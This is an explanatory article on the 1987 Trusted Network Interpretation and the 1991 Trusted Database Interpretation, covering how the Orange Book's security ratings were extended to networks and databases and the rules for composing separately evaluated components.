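# The Trusted Network and Database Interpretations and the problem of composing evaluated components

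## What did a trusted-system rating cover?

The National Computer Security Center (NCSC), part of the National Security Agency, issued the Trusted Network Interpretation (TNI) in 1987 and the Trusted Database Management System Interpretation (TDI) in 1991. Both extended the Orange Book, the US Defense Department's criteria for rating how far a computer can be trusted with classified information. The Orange Book dealt with single computers, while the TNI applied its ratings to networks and the TDI to database systems. Both therefore had to specify when evaluators can work out the security of a whole system from separate evaluations of its parts, and both allow this only under certain conditions. The same question now arises for AI agents, which developers assemble from separately tested models, tools and control software.

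### A Secret file and a Confidential user

The ratings grew out of the military problem of protecting classified work on shared computers. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, recounts that defence agencies ran their classified jobs on machines in locked vaults before time-sharing put many users on one machine at once. By 1970 the Air Force's Military Airlift Command wanted to handle occasional classified missions on a mainframe that people with no clearance also used. An expert task force under Willis Ware had just concluded that late-1960s technology could not make such a system safe.

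A computer might hold a file marked Secret and be used by a clerk cleared only for Confidential, the level below. The Orange Book has two kinds of rule that affect whether the clerk can read the file.

Under mandatory access control, the system attaches a sensitivity label to every file and every running program. A label consists of a level (Unclassified, Confidential, Secret or Top Secret) and a set of categories, such as the names of special projects. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's. Under the criteria that the Department of Defense (1985) adopted as its standard, a program may read a file only if the program's label dominates the file's, and may write to a file only if the file's label dominates the program's. The clerk's programs run at Confidential or lower, so they cannot read the Secret file.

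The rule on writing lets the clerk's programs add to a Secret file but stops an officer's program, running at Secret, from writing to a Confidential one. It is meant to defeat Trojan horses, which are programs that do something useful and also something hidden. A Trojan horse run by the officer would have the officer's right to read the Secret file. Without the rule, it could copy the contents, without the officer noticing, into a Confidential file that the clerk could read.

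Discretionary access control depends on the user's identity. The officer who owns the file decides which people or groups may use it, and people with permission can often grant it to others. If the officer adds the clerk to the file's access list, the clerk passes the discretionary check but still fails the mandatory one, and so cannot read the file. A colleague who has a Secret clearance but is not on the list cannot read it either. Access to classified information requires both a clearance and a need to know, and ordinary users cannot waive the clearance requirement by changing a label.

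### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

Such rules are worth little if a program can get round them. In 1972 a panel that the Air Force had convened under James Anderson and Ted Glaser proposed that secure systems be built around a reference monitor, a mechanism standing between programs and data. It has to have three properties:

- It checks every access. If a backup utility can read the disk directly, the clerk needs only the backup utility.
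- Nobody can tamper with it. The clerk's programs must be unable to alter the monitor's code or the labels it consults.
- It is small and simple enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Smallness was the hardest requirement for products to meet. In many commercial operating systems, the code that enforced security was spread throughout the system, and the Department of Defense wanted criteria that could rate these systems too. The Orange Book therefore uses a broader term, the trusted computing base (TCB), for all the hardware, firmware and software that enforce a system's security policy. The TCB is a small kernel in a well-designed system but may be nearly everything in a poorly structured one.

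The edge of the TCB is the security perimeter. Code inside it must be correct, because it has to enforce the policy even when code outside is buggy or hostile. By the Orange Book's definition, a TCB's ability to enforce its policy depends solely on the mechanisms inside it and on administrators entering correct information, such as each user's clearance. This made rating practical because evaluators could find the boundary and examine only what lay inside it.

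### The evaluation classes

The Orange Book sorts systems into seven evaluation classes. Each includes the requirements of the classes below it.

| Class | Name | What it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D | Minimal protection | Nothing. This class is for systems that went through evaluation and failed to reach a higher one. |
| C1 | Discretionary security protection | Login and discretionary access control, for cooperating users who all work at the same level of sensitivity. |
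| C2 | Controlled access protection | Control down to the single user, an audit trail of what each person did, and no leftover data in storage that passes from one program to another. |
| B1 | Labeled security protection | Sensitivity labels, mandatory access control, and at least an informal model of the security policy. |
| B2 | Structured protection | A formal policy model, both kinds of access control over everything in the system, a search for covert channels, and a TCB with its protection-critical parts set apart. |
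| B3 | Security domains | A TCB that has all three reference monitor properties, with inessential code moved out of it, and procedures for recovering safely from a crash. |
| A1 | Verified design | No new architecture or policy beyond B3, but a formal specification of the design, with formal verification against the policy model. |

Starting at B2, a rating covered covert channels, which are paths that let a program pass information against the policy without opening a forbidden file. For example, a Secret program could signal a Confidential one by filling and emptying the disk in a pattern while the Confidential program watches how much space is free. Designers can rarely remove every covert channel without slowing the system, so the Department of Defense offered rough thresholds for their speed. It considered more than 100 bits per second high, since many terminals of the day ran at about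 that speed, and less than 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings.

A rating combined a product's security features with the assurance that they worked, and near the top of the scale, as in the step from B3 to A1, almost all of the difference lay in the assurance. Testing supplied some of that assurance. For a C rating, a team of at least two people spent one to three months on the product and devised at least five attacks of their own. For A1, the minimum was three people, three months and twenty-five attacks. But the Department conceded that no test of something as complex as a computer could be exhaustive, so it kept systems with security added to an existing design in the lower classes, where evaluators had little evidence besides test results. A high rating rested on an argument about the structure of one particular TCB, and that argument might not hold once someone added to the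 TCB or joined it to another.

### Evaluation, certification and accreditation

A rating was also only one of three judgements required before a computer could handle classified information, each made by different people.

The NCSC was responsible for evaluating products. A vendor submitted a finished product with its design documents and source code, and made staff available to answer questions. An NCSC team checked the product against each requirement, published a report, and listed the product and its class on the Evaluated Products List. The Department of Defense described this evaluation as "completely divorced" from any particular application or processing environment.

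Certification was a technical assessment of whether an installed system, with its particular users and data, met the security requirements set for it. Agencies arranged it under their own policies and used the NCSC's report as one input. The report left out much of what they had to consider: guards and locks, staff vetting, communication lines, stray electronic emissions from the equipment, and how administrators had set the machine up.

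Accreditation was a decision to accept the remaining risk. An official called the Designated Approving Authority formally authorised the system to process specified information in a specified place, and remained responsible for the system's security.

So if an air base bought an operating system with a B2 rating, the rating alone did not allow the clerk to log in while the machine held Secret files. The certifiers might find that the base had configured the product badly, or the approving official might judge that B2 was too weak for that mix of people and data. A second base with the same operating system could reuse the evaluation but had to repeat certification and accreditation. The attraction of rating products was this reuse, which the TNI and TDI tried to extend from whole products to parts.

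### One system, one boundary

The Orange Book let designers build a system however they liked, so long as the system as a whole had one clearly distinguished TCB with a definite boundary. Its requirements applied to the system's components as a set, not necessarily to each one. The Department of Defense noted in the preface that some components of a trusted system might be completely untrusted, and that others might have individual ratings above or below that of the whole. A system's class therefore came from evaluating everything inside the boundary together, not from averaging its components' classes or taking the lowest.

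That worked well enough while one company designed the hardware and operating system, or at least took responsibility for them. Marvin Schaefer, one of the Orange Book's architects, recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the book's classes were explicitly directed at standalone computers, although many of its authors thought the principles would also serve for databases and networks. The principles perhaps did, but the evaluation procedure was harder to extend.

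Database software shows the problem. An operating system can label a file Secret or Confidential, but a database may keep both Secret and Confidential records in one file. To keep those records apart, the database program has to enforce mandatory access control itself, which puts it inside the TCB. The TCB then contains code from two companies. The Center had evaluated the operating system without the database. The database company could hand over its own source code but probably not its supplier's, and it might want to sell the same product for use on several operating systems. If each pairing were treated as a new system, it would have needed a complete evaluation, repeated whenever either company released an update.

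The National Computer Security Center's *Trusted Database Management System Interpretation of the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1991) explains that different organisations produced the parts of a system, but evaluation and certification both required a view of the whole. It identifies three situations in which this caused problems: systems built from several vendors' parts, rated products that their makers had since improved, and families of similar systems that ran on different hardware. It also acknowledges that no widely accepted method existed for dividing an assessment into pieces and combining the results. Nobody could yet establish how trustworthy a system was from an arbitrary collection of its parts.

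The same problem was more obvious in networks. Vendors designed switches, encryption devices and host computers for many different networks, most of which did not exist when the vendor finished the product. The National Computer Security Center's *Trusted Network Interpretation* (1987) stated that the aim was to evaluate each component once and reuse the result in every network that included it.

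### The two Interpretations

The TNI is dated 31 July 1987 and is known as the Red Book, after the colour of its cover. It was written by a working group of eight, chaired by Alfred Arsenault of the NCSC. The other members were Robert Morris and Jack Moskowitz of the NCSC; Marshall Abrams, Jonathan Millen and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE, a non-profit research corporation that advised the government; Roger Schell of Gemini Computers; and Stephen Walker of Trusted Information Systems. Several had helped to shape the Orange Book's approach. Schell had been the Center's deputy director, LaPadula had co-written the best-known mathematical model of the label rules, and Walker, according to Lipner, had moved the Defense Department from commissioning its own secure systems to rating commercial ones.

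The TNI stays close to the Orange Book. Part I goes through the criteria class by class and interprets each for networks, treating a network either as one system under one accrediting authority or as separately accredited systems joined together. Part II covers services that rarely arise on a single machine, such as protection against denial of service, and gives them looser ratings such as "none", "minimum", "fair" and "good". Three appendices cover rating components, the rationale for dividing a TCB among them, and connecting systems that different officials have accredited.

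The TDI took longer. Multilevel databases had attracted much less research than operating systems, mainly because few people believed anyone could build a secure database on an untrusted operating system, and commercial trusted operating systems only began to appear in the mid-1980s. In June 1986 the NCSC held an invitational workshop in Baltimore, where researchers, database vendors, other companies and government staff discussed which aspects of trust were defined well enough to assess repeatably and objectively. A working group then produced three drafts, each open to public comment, before the final version of April 1991. Unlike the TNI, the TDI names no authors. The NCSC explained that naming a few would slight the many other contributors.

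The first part of the TDI covers any trusted system built from parts, not just databases. It introduces "TCB subsets", layers of a TCB that evaluators may assess separately under stated conditions. The Center included this material because no earlier publication had covered it, and meant it to apply to other shared software too, such as electronic mail.

Both documents were meant to show manufacturers what to build, give evaluators and approving officials a way to measure trust, and give government buyers requirements they could write into contracts.

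Both were also provisional. In each foreword, Patrick Gallagher, the Center's director, announced a trial period of at least one year, after which the Center would make any necessary changes and issue a revised version. A National Academies report written after the TNI came out still referred to its "current and anticipated versions". No revised edition of either document seems to have followed. The standards agency NIST lists the TNI only as Version 1 on its page for the *DoD Rainbow Series* (1985), the Department of Defense Computer Security Center's set of colour-coded manuals, to which all these books belong. The page marks the series as withdrawn on 1 January 2000. Its list is incomplete and omits the TDI, but the University of Houston's *Rainbow Series* page gives a single edition of the TDI, from April 1991, although it marks another manual as a second version.

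The National Computer Security Center instead supplemented the TNI with its *Trusted Network Interpretation Environments Guideline* and the TDI with five technical reports. The first *NCSC Technical Report* of the five, by Ashby, Jajodia and Smith, dealt with inference and aggregation, the ways users can piece together secrets from data they are allowed to see. The TDI's planned year of practical experience may have been slow to start, since Chokhani (1992) still listed evaluating database systems among the Center's future plans. By 2003 the Federation of American Scientists was telling readers of its online copies that a scheme based on the Common Criteria, an international successor, had superseded the Orange and Red Books.

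## How can a whole network have one rating?

A network could have an Orange Book class only if it counted as one system, which depended mainly on who was responsible for it. The National Computer Security Center's TNI described two ways to view a network, which led to different kinds of approval.

### One system or several

In the single trusted system view, one authority accredits the whole network and one security policy applies throughout. Several authorities can take part if the network will carry information from each of them, but they must approve it as a single system. Evaluators can rate such a network on the usual scale, and the class means the same as it would for one computer. The Center's examples included packet-switching networks, local area networks, private telephone exchanges and Blacker, an encryption system for the military's Defense Data Network. Another example was a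 virtual machine monitor, a program that makes one computer behave like several, so a single physical computer could count as a network.

In the other view, a network is a set of separately accredited systems that different organisations build and run. Each system has an accreditation range, the span of sensitivity levels that its own approving official allows it to handle. Suppose an air base's computer has a range of Confidential to Secret, and a headquarters computer has a range of Secret to Top Secret. The two officials can agree to let the computers exchange Secret information but nothing else, because Secret is the only level in both ranges.

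The Center conceded that rating a network of this kind might not be practical, and then the officials had to judge its security without an evaluation. A single class could also mislead them. If someone connects two A1 systems to two B2 systems, the whole network can get no more than B2, although the two A1 systems and the link between them may deserve more trust. Instead of a rating, the Center offered rules for which systems in such networks may connect to each other. The distinction outlasted the TNI, and the *Reference Guide for Security in Networks* (2001) still uses the terms "unified networks" and "independently accredited systems".

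In *Networks are Systems*, a discussion paper for the Defense Department's workshop on network security, Rushby (1985) argued that security is a property of systems and that a network is just one way to build a system. He wanted the Department to revise the Orange Book to cover networks instead of writing separate criteria for them. He also objected to the organisers' plan to cover only long-distance packet-switched networks, since designers were starting to build ordinary computers out of several communicating processors. The TNI partly matched his position. It was a separate book, but it covered networks of any size and treated a ratable network as one trusted computer system whose parts happen to be in different places.

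### The architecture comes first

The TNI requires a network's sponsor, the organisation that submits it for evaluation, to start with two documents. The network security architecture sets out the policies, objectives and protocols. The network security design specifies the interfaces and services that each component must provide. Two designs can follow the same architecture and still be incompatible.

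Evaluators need both documents before they assess the network or any of its components. The Center also required them to evaluate the documents, by judging whether they could rate a network built to the specification. The documents have to define each component's security functions completely and unambiguously, because different companies may build the components without consulting each other.

The architect also has to show how controls inside each machine produce the intended rule about connections between machines. Network managers tend to think about policy in terms of connections, such as which host computers may communicate with each other, while a reference monitor works with subjects (running programs) and objects (files and other containers of information) inside one machine. In a network with end-to-end encryption, for example, a key distribution centre decides which pairs of hosts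 may communicate and gives matching keys only to the encryption devices in front of those hosts. The devices enforce that decision because they cannot decrypt anything else.

### One trusted computing base in several boxes

A single trusted network has a single trusted computing base, which the TNI calls the network trusted computing base (NTCB). The part inside each component is that component's NTCB partition. The partitions do not overlap, and together make up the whole NTCB. A component that enforces none of the policy has no partition, and another's partition may do only one job, such as collecting audit records.

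If a host computer already has its own rating, its TCB has the same boundary as its partition only if the earlier evaluation used the policy that the network now assigns to the host. For example, a network may require a B2 host to accept user identities that another host has checked. If the evaluators never considered that task, some of the code that performs it may lie outside the TCB they examined. Even when the boundaries match, the Center saw no fixed relationship between a host's class and its network's class.

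Each partition controls access only within its own component. If a clerk logged in at host A requests a file on host B, host A sends the clerk's identity to host B, which creates a surrogate, a local process that acts for the clerk. Host B's partition checks the surrogate against the file's label and access list, much as it would check a local user. If the surrogate passes, host B can send a copy of the file to host A. Host B's access list doesn't control who can read that copy, but the mandatory label still applies because it travels with the information and host A's partition must enforce it.

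The Center let designers spread discretionary control over several components, but required each partition to provide all the mandatory control over its own subjects. Components run at their own pace, and a message between them may take any length of time, so a mandatory control that depended on the state of several components at once would need something like a network-wide clock, which the Center considered impractical. Partitions therefore only exchange messages, and a partition that loses contact with the others must not start allowing accesses that it should refuse.

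At B2, every partition must protect its own code from interference, have a modular structure and give each user no more privilege than the job requires. Evaluating the partitions separately saves work, but evaluators must still test the assembled system. They try to penetrate both the individual partitions and the complete NTCB. They also test each security mechanism with all the components that implement it running together, in addition to any tests of single components. The sponsor lists the permitted configurations, including network sizes, and only a change outside that list requires new tests.

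### Why good parts are neither enough nor always needed

The Center rejected a simple rule that every component must meet every requirement of the class sought for the network, and gave two examples to show why.

Two trusted computers that exchange labelled files over a direct connection can each satisfy the Orange Book's requirement for label integrity, which is that exported data carry an accurate and unambiguous label, even if their designers chose different codes for the labels. If one machine writes Secret as 2 and the other reads 2 as Confidential, a Secret file becomes available to a clerk cleared only for Confidential as soon as it arrives. An evaluator examining either machine alone would find no fault, so the requirement can hold for every component and still fail for the network. From B1 upwards, the TNI therefore requires labels to have the same meaning across the network, although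 each component may store them in its own form.

The second example concerns the requirement that a system with mandatory access control support at least two sensitivity levels. The network consists of ordinary hosts that cannot keep labels. Each works at one level, some at Secret and others at Confidential. The designers place a trusted interface unit between each host and the shared cable. The unit attaches the host's level to every outgoing message and checks the label on every incoming one, so a Confidential host receives only Confidential messages. The network therefore supports two levels, although each host supports only one. It relies on the interface units, rather than the hosts, to keep the levels separate. Because the cable carries messages at both levels, the unit in front of a Confidential host has to read Secret messages too, and must be trusted to pass on only the Confidential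 ones.

Heckman and Schell (2016), in *Using Proven Reference Monitor Patterns for Security Evaluation*, describe a large system designed along these lines to replace the Air Force's secure computing service in the Pentagon. Grumman Data Systems won the contract in 1988. The system had to serve more than 3,000 users of classified data at 1,000 terminals. No major vendor then sold a multilevel computer that met even the B2 standard, and building one could have taken a decade. Grumman instead used three IBM mainframes with only C2 protection, one each for Unclassified, Secret and Top Secret work, and put them behind 18 smaller machines. Two of these handled logins and the rest enforced the mandatory policy. The smaller machines ran a security kernel from Gemini Computers that had an A1 evaluation, and the whole system was designed to reach A1. Schell had helped to write the TNI while at Gemini,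 so this is an insider's account, but it shows how much work a designer could avoid by not requiring every component to meet every requirement.

Both of the Center's examples depend on how the parts are arranged. To know whether a component needs to meet a requirement, and whether meeting it will be enough, evaluators must know what the architecture assigns to the other components.

### The four axioms

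The TNI's Appendix B contains an argument that a set of separate reference monitors can amount to a single one. The Center based it on four axioms:

1. Each subject stays in one component for as long as it exists.
2. A subject can directly access only the objects in its own component.
3. Each component has a reference monitor that checks every access made there, and all the monitors enforce the same access control policy.
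4. The channels between components do not compromise the information that they carry.

The argument takes the three properties of a reference monitor in turn, starting with the checking of every access.

Suppose the network has *n* components and component *i* has the monitor *M<sub>i</sub>*. Take any access by a subject *s* to an object *o*. By the first axiom, *s* is in exactly one component, say component *i*. By the second, *o* is also in component *i*. By the third, *M<sub>i</sub>* checks the access. Since this holds for any *s* and *o*, the monitors together check every access in the network.

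An attacker can tamper with the collection only by tampering with at least one of its monitors, and each monitor resists tampering. No access crosses from one component to another, so evaluators can show that the collection is correct by showing that each monitor is correct. For ten components they need ten analyses, without separate analyses of the 45 pairs. The collection therefore has all three properties and is a reference monitor for the network.

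Those steps concern only accesses and do not use the fourth axiom. But without that axiom the conclusion would be of little use, because information could leak or change on its way between components without anyone making a forbidden access.

For a class of B2 or above, each monitor needs a formal model of the policy it enforces. The Center allowed a packet switch and a mainframe, for example, to have quite different models, provided that each model correctly represents the share of the common policy that the architecture gives to that component.

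### Cutting the bus

The Center supported this conclusion with a thought experiment. It starts with a computer that evaluators already know how to rate and turns it into a network while still following the Orange Book's rules.

1. Take a computer with several processors connected by one bus, the internal link over which they share memory. It has a single TCB, rated B2 or higher. Any process can run on any processor and share memory with any other.
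2. Imagine a network that satisfies the four axioms, and simulate it on this computer. Give each network component a processor of its own, and run all of that component's subjects there. Represent each of its communication devices by a device that only that processor can use, and join the devices with external cables in the same pattern as the network's channels.
3. Look at what the processors now share. Subjects in different components never access the same objects, so no application memory is in use by two processors. All communication between components goes through the external cables, so no messages travel between processors inside the machine.
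4. Move each application's memory to the processor that uses it. Give every processor its own copy of the TCB's code, and split up the TCB's tables in the same way. The only tables that processors would have to share are those describing shared resources, and there are none.
5. The bus now carries nothing. Cut it. The system works as it did before and still complies with the criteria.
6. Remove from each copy of the TCB the driver software for devices that its processor does not have, and put each processor in a separate box. The result is the network that the experiment set out to simulate.
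7. Replace the TCB in any box with another that has the same top-level specification and at least the same assurance, and that follows the same protocols on its channels.

The system still has one TCB that meets the criteria after each step. The Center concluded that a single TCB can consist of partitions in separate boxes.

The Center presented this as an informal argument, and its weak point is the last step, which replaces a box's TCB with a different one. Before that step, every box holds a copy of the same TCB, which one team has evaluated as a whole. The experiment shows that evaluators can take an evaluated system apart. Someone who builds a network from several vendors' products is combining separate products instead, and needs the replacement step for nearly every box. That step is safe only if each new TCB follows the channel protocols completely, including what the labels mean.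 The argument depends on the assumption that independently written TCBs do this, which was false in the example of the two label codes.

The experiment also assumes that the driver for each communication device implements its protocol correctly. On a channel that carries several levels, the driver is a trusted subject, allowed to handle information in ways that ordinary programs may not. If engineers wrote it specially for the network, the evaluation of the original computer would not have covered it. The argument shows only that physical separation does not by itself prevent a system from having a single TCB, so evaluators could apply the Orange Book to networks without a new theory of security.

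### What the axioms exclude

The first axiom excludes programs that move from one machine to another while they run. A program can still start a process on a remote machine, but the new process counts as a new subject because it has access to a different set of objects, and the remote machine's monitor controls it.

The second excludes memory shared between components and any direct reading of another machine's disk. A designer can treat several processors that must share memory as one component. Components must otherwise communicate by message. The Center thought a message in transit was not a shared object, as long as no subject could access the information until it had arrived in the receiving component.

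The third axiom prevents a component from leaving its mandatory access decisions to a central server. The component may send information about its state elsewhere, for instance to help the network recover from a failure, but its own monitor must make each decision using information it holds locally. If a component's subjects and objects are all at one level, the axiom allows its monitor to grant every request, which is how untrusted single-level hosts can belong to the network.

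Rushby had already pointed out a problem with replacing direct access with messages. On a single computer, a Secret program can safely read a Confidential file, because the file is passive and cannot act on being read. On a network, the Secret program's machine has to send a request, and the machine that holds the file has to interpret it. A Trojan horse on the Secret machine could encode secrets in its choice of requests, and an accomplice on the Confidential machine could record them.

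Sending information upwards has a similar flaw. A Confidential machine that sends a file to a Secret one needs an acknowledgement that it arrived, since the receiver may have run out of disk space or may reject the file. A Trojan horse on the Secret machine could encode secrets in these acknowledgements. Rushby concluded that an untrusted system cannot securely request a service from another untrusted system at a lower or higher level.

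Surrogates solve part of this problem. If the remote host is trusted to keep the two levels apart, the request can travel as Secret information to a surrogate that runs at Secret and reads the Confidential file locally, so no Confidential program sees the request. But this does not work if the remote host handles only Confidential information, and it does not solve the problem of acknowledgements. Rushby thought that a service that answers lower-level clients would need a trusted monitor written for that service, because only the application knows whether it has done what the client asked. The TNI allows for such software as "trusted network services", which are part of the NTCB but outside the security kernel. However, each one adds code that evaluators have to examine and makes it harder to keep the NTCB small and simple.

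The remaining issue is covert channels. The Center noted that communication between components creates more of them, for example in message headers, and it kept the Orange Book's guidance on how fast a covert channel may be. Rushby was less willing to tolerate them. Distributed systems need fast communications to work, so he considered it very dangerous to assume that their covert channels would be slow.

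### Why so much depends on the channels

Evaluators can check the first three axioms largely by examining one component at a time. The fourth concerns communication between components. A label is much more likely to be changed, accidentally or deliberately, on a network than inside a single computer, where it usually travels only a short distance across a circuit board or a bus. The thought experiment moved all communication between processors from the bus to external cables and assumed that the cables were safe.

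To make the assumption usable, the Center defined a channel as "Security-Compliant" if the enforcement of the network's policy depends only on properties of the channel that evaluators have examined or that the sponsor has written into the administrators' manual as conditions of installation. Sponsors had to consider four dangers: outsiders could read or alter the information, security-critical messages could fail to arrive, noise could corrupt data such as labels, and programs could use the channel for covert signalling. Evaluators dealt with covert signalling in their normal analysis of the drivers. For each of the other dangers, the sponsor could restrict what the channel carries, add protection such as encryption at both ends, or state in the manual what kind of channel the installer must provide.

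If a cable connects two trusted processors, one working and one on standby, the sponsor can simply state that the cable must be reliable and must lie inside a guarded area. The owner can later fit a faster cable without a new evaluation, but the approving official has to accredit the system again. If two trusted systems exchange files over a noisy public line, both need encryption and tamper-evident seals inside their partitions. Evaluators check that these work correctly, and the official decides whether they are strong enough for the information being sent.

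A network's rating remains valid in most installations if the protection is inside the partitions. If the rating depends instead on conditions in the manual, it is valid only when the installer meets them, and the evaluators never see whether that happens.

A sponsor might use the fourth axiom to avoid the difficult part of an evaluation. The Center considered a network in which hosts at several levels send unencrypted messages through one packet switch. The switch determines each host's level from the port its cable is plugged into, and it keeps the levels apart. The natural approach is to treat the switch as a component with its own reference monitor. The Center's general rule supports this, since it requires a complex channel, meaning one containing programs that could reach the information, to be divided further into components and simpler channels.

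But the sponsor could treat the switch as part of the channels and state in the manual that every channel between hosts must be secure. Evaluators would then leave out the one device that separates Secret from Confidential. The Center did not forbid this, but it observed that the evaluated system would be "an uninteresting subset" of the intended one, and the approving official would have to judge the switch without the evaluators' help. Two networks with the same class could therefore offer very different protection, depending on how their sponsors divided components from channels.

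### A policy agreed in advance

The argument also depends on the monitors enforcing a single policy. The Center held that nobody can evaluate a network unless all the organisations whose information it handles have first adopted a uniform security policy, stated in terms of people's access to information.

The Center expected mandatory access control to be easy to agree on. The organisations have to decide which of each other's clearances to accept, and for what information. A company with no classification scheme can join by treating all its information as one level and all its staff as cleared for it. Discretionary policies vary much more in how they group users, what they protect and who may pass permissions on. The Center thought the supporting policies, on how to identify users and what to record about them, might be the hardest to agree on.

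This requirement excludes most networks that grow when people link systems they already have. The Center acknowledged that assessing the risk of such networks was an important problem, but the four axioms don't address it. They apply to a network planned from the top down, where the planner starts with a policy for the whole network and gives each component a share of it. Evaluators then check each component against its share, rather than work out what a collection of existing products will do when connected.

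Heckman and Schell accept that no general solution to that second problem exists and that one may be impossible. They count only two methods of composition as proven, the partitioned TCB and the layered TCB subsets that the TDI later described. Their best evidence for the partitioned method is Blacker. Its four kinds of device encrypted traffic between hosts and controlled which hosts could communicate, on a network of up to 50,000. Evaluators rated the whole system A1. It used the same off-the-shelf Gemini kernel as Grumman's design.

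Blacker shows that the method could work at scale and at the highest class. Heckman and Schell also argue that restricting designers to these two methods would rule out few, if any, common uses of the Internet. Their large network examples offer less support for this broader claim, because in each case one government body could settle the policy and architecture before anyone built the parts. The National Security Agency produced Blacker, and the Air Force commissioned the Pentagon system.

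A company that made network equipment for general sale had no such customer. To get a reusable evaluation, it had to design its product for an architecture whose eventual users might not yet have met or agreed on a policy.

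## Can a network component be rated on its own?

The National Computer Security Center addressed this difficulty in Appendix A of the TNI. Under its guidelines, evaluators can rate a single component, such as a packet switch or a file server, against a network that exists only as a description. Anyone who later builds a network that fits the description can use the component without having it evaluated again. The appendix is optional, and a sponsor can still submit a network for evaluation as a whole.

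A stand-alone computer has to meet every requirement of its class. A component can rely on other components to meet some of them, so a buyer needs to know more than its class. The Center would have liked to describe each component's security properties exactly, but settled for three facts: the component's class, its type, and its target architecture. The type identifies the policies the component enforces, and the target architecture includes the services that other devices must provide.

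### Fifteen types of component

The Center sorted the Orange Book's security features into four groups and gave each a letter: M for mandatory access control, D for discretionary access control, I for identification and authentication of users, and A for audit. A packet switch that only separates data by sensitivity level is an M-component. A machine that checks logins for the whole network is an I-component, and one that does all four jobs is an MIAD-component.

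Four letters allow sixteen combinations. A component with none of the four has no requirements to meet and needs no evaluation, although a secure network can still include it if the architecture gives it nothing to enforce. The other fifteen have these limits:

| Component types | Lowest class | Highest class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | C1 | C2 |
| D, DI | C1 | C2+ |
| A, DA, IA, IAD | C2 | C2+ |
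| M, MD, MA, MI, MDA, MDI, MIA, MIAD | B1 | A1 |

The lowest class for a type is generally the first with a relevant Orange Book requirement, and the highest is the class with the most demanding such requirement.

The class C2+, which does not exist in the Orange Book, means that a component has B3's features for discretionary control or audit without B3's assurance. The Orange Book's requirements for these features increase at B3, which demands access control lists and alarms that warn an administrator of trouble as it happens. A file server could have such lists without enforcing any mandatory policy. The Center did not want to call such a server B3, because that class also implies high assurance, which the Orange Book demands mainly for the sake of mandatory controls.

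The highest rating available to an I-component is less clear. The Center's table puts it at C2, and its detailed guidelines for I-components recognise only C1 and C2. But the accompanying text describes ratings "ranging from C1 to A1 for type I components" and attributes the higher ones to the need to protect mandatory labels. The text and the table agree only if "type I" covers every type that includes I, such as MI, which can reach A1. The Center probably meant this, since it assigned establishing a user's clearance to M-components.

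A component with all the letters relevant to its class must meet the same requirements as a stand-alone system of that class. A C1 computer corresponds to a C1 DI-component, a C2 computer to a C2 IAD-component, and a computer at B1 or above to an MIAD-component of the same class.

A component with fewer letters has less to do, but its designers must specify how it will work with the components that do the rest. An M-component, for instance, does not need to store audit records, but it has to produce them and send them to a component that does. If no users connect to it directly, it can also omit the trusted path, which assures users that they are communicating with the trusted computing base and not with a program imitating it. A D-component does not check passwords, so its designers have to document how it gets the identity of the user requesting a file, and evaluators have to confirm that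 the method is good enough for the policy.

### Joining components of the same type

The composition rules in the appendix specify when builders can join rated components and what class the result receives. The result is itself a component, so builders can join it to others under the same rules.

When a builder connects two D-components directly, both must use the same protocol for passing user identities. The protocol must also suit the network's policy. If the policy grants access to individual users, a protocol that merges all users into one network identity is unsuitable, even if both components follow it correctly. The builder must also show that the two components' discretionary policies together support the whole network's policy. Similar rules for I-components and A-components require the combined component to follow the network's protocol for authentication or audit data.

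For M-components, the Center gave more specific rules. If a connection carries several sensitivity levels, both ends must use the same labelling protocol and cover the same range of levels. Requiring the same protocol rules out the pair of computers that used different codes for Secret. If a connection carries only one level, both ends must be set to that level.

Which range applies depends on the class. From B2 upwards, each communication device has its own minimum and maximum level. A B2 computer that handles Confidential to Top Secret can therefore have a port restricted to Confidential and Secret, and a builder can connect that port to a computer that handles only those two levels. A B1 computer has no separate labels for its devices, so the rules use the range of the whole machine. If both computers were B1, they could not share a multilevel connection, because one handles Top Secret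 and the other does not.

If components of the same type meet these conditions, the combined component receives the lowest class among them. For example, an A1 M-component joined to a B2 M-component gives a B2 M-component.

### Joining components of different types

The lowest class does not always decide the result when the components enforce different policies. The rules for pairs are:

| Components joined | Condition | Class of the result |
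| --- | --- | --- |
| M and D | D is C2 | B1 if M is B1, otherwise B2 |
| M and D | D is C2+ | Same as M |
| M and A | A is C2 | B1 if M is B1, otherwise B2 |
| M and A | A is C2+ | Same as M |
| M and I | I is C2 | Same as M |
| D and I | I is C1 | C1 |
| D and I | I is C2 | Same as D |
| D and A | D is C2 or C2+ | The lower of the two |
| I and A | I is C2 | Same as A |

Joining an A1 packet switch, which is an M-component, to a file server rated as a C2 D-component produces a B2 MD-component. That class is lower than the switch's but higher than the file server's. If the file server is rated C2+ instead, the combination is rated A1.

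The Orange Book's requirements for discretionary control are the same at C2, B1 and B2, so a C2 file server already provides everything that a B2 system needs from it. B3 adds access control lists. A C2 server may lack them, which limits the combination to B2 whatever the switch's class. A C2+ server has them, and A1 requires no further discretionary features, so the combination's rating then depends on the switch's class.

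But the file server's assurance has not improved. A combination rated A1 can include a file server whose discretionary controls never received the scrutiny that A1 requires for the switch, so a buyer would be wrong to assume that the rating describes every control in the network.

The rules for connecting the two components limit the harm this can do. An M-component may connect to a D-component only through a single-level device, set to the highest level of data that the D-component processes. If the server holds Secret files, it must be attached to a Secret port. If its discretionary controls fail completely, the switch will still keep Secret files from reaching a Confidential machine. Only people who have a Secret clearance but are not on the access list could wrongly read them. The builder must also ensure that every outside request for data held by the combined component passes both the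 mandatory and the discretionary checks.

The Center's example of a whole network has two hosts that enforce mandatory control, one B3 and one A1, along with a C2+ file server, a C2+ machine that collects audit records and a C2 machine that identifies users. The lowest class among the components that enforce mandatory control is B3. The C2+ machines don't lower that, and C2 is enough for identification, so the network is B3. With a C2 file server instead of a C2+ one, the network would fall to B2.

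For combinations of three or four policies, the builder must follow the rules for the smaller combinations they contain. The list of resulting classes is incomplete. For example, the Center gave no class for an MIAD-component with C2+ discretionary control and C2 audit, although the rule for M and A would limit it to B2.

### What the rules take for granted

All these results hold only if the connections do not violate any assumption that evaluators made when they rated the components individually. The Center set out this condition before the rules.

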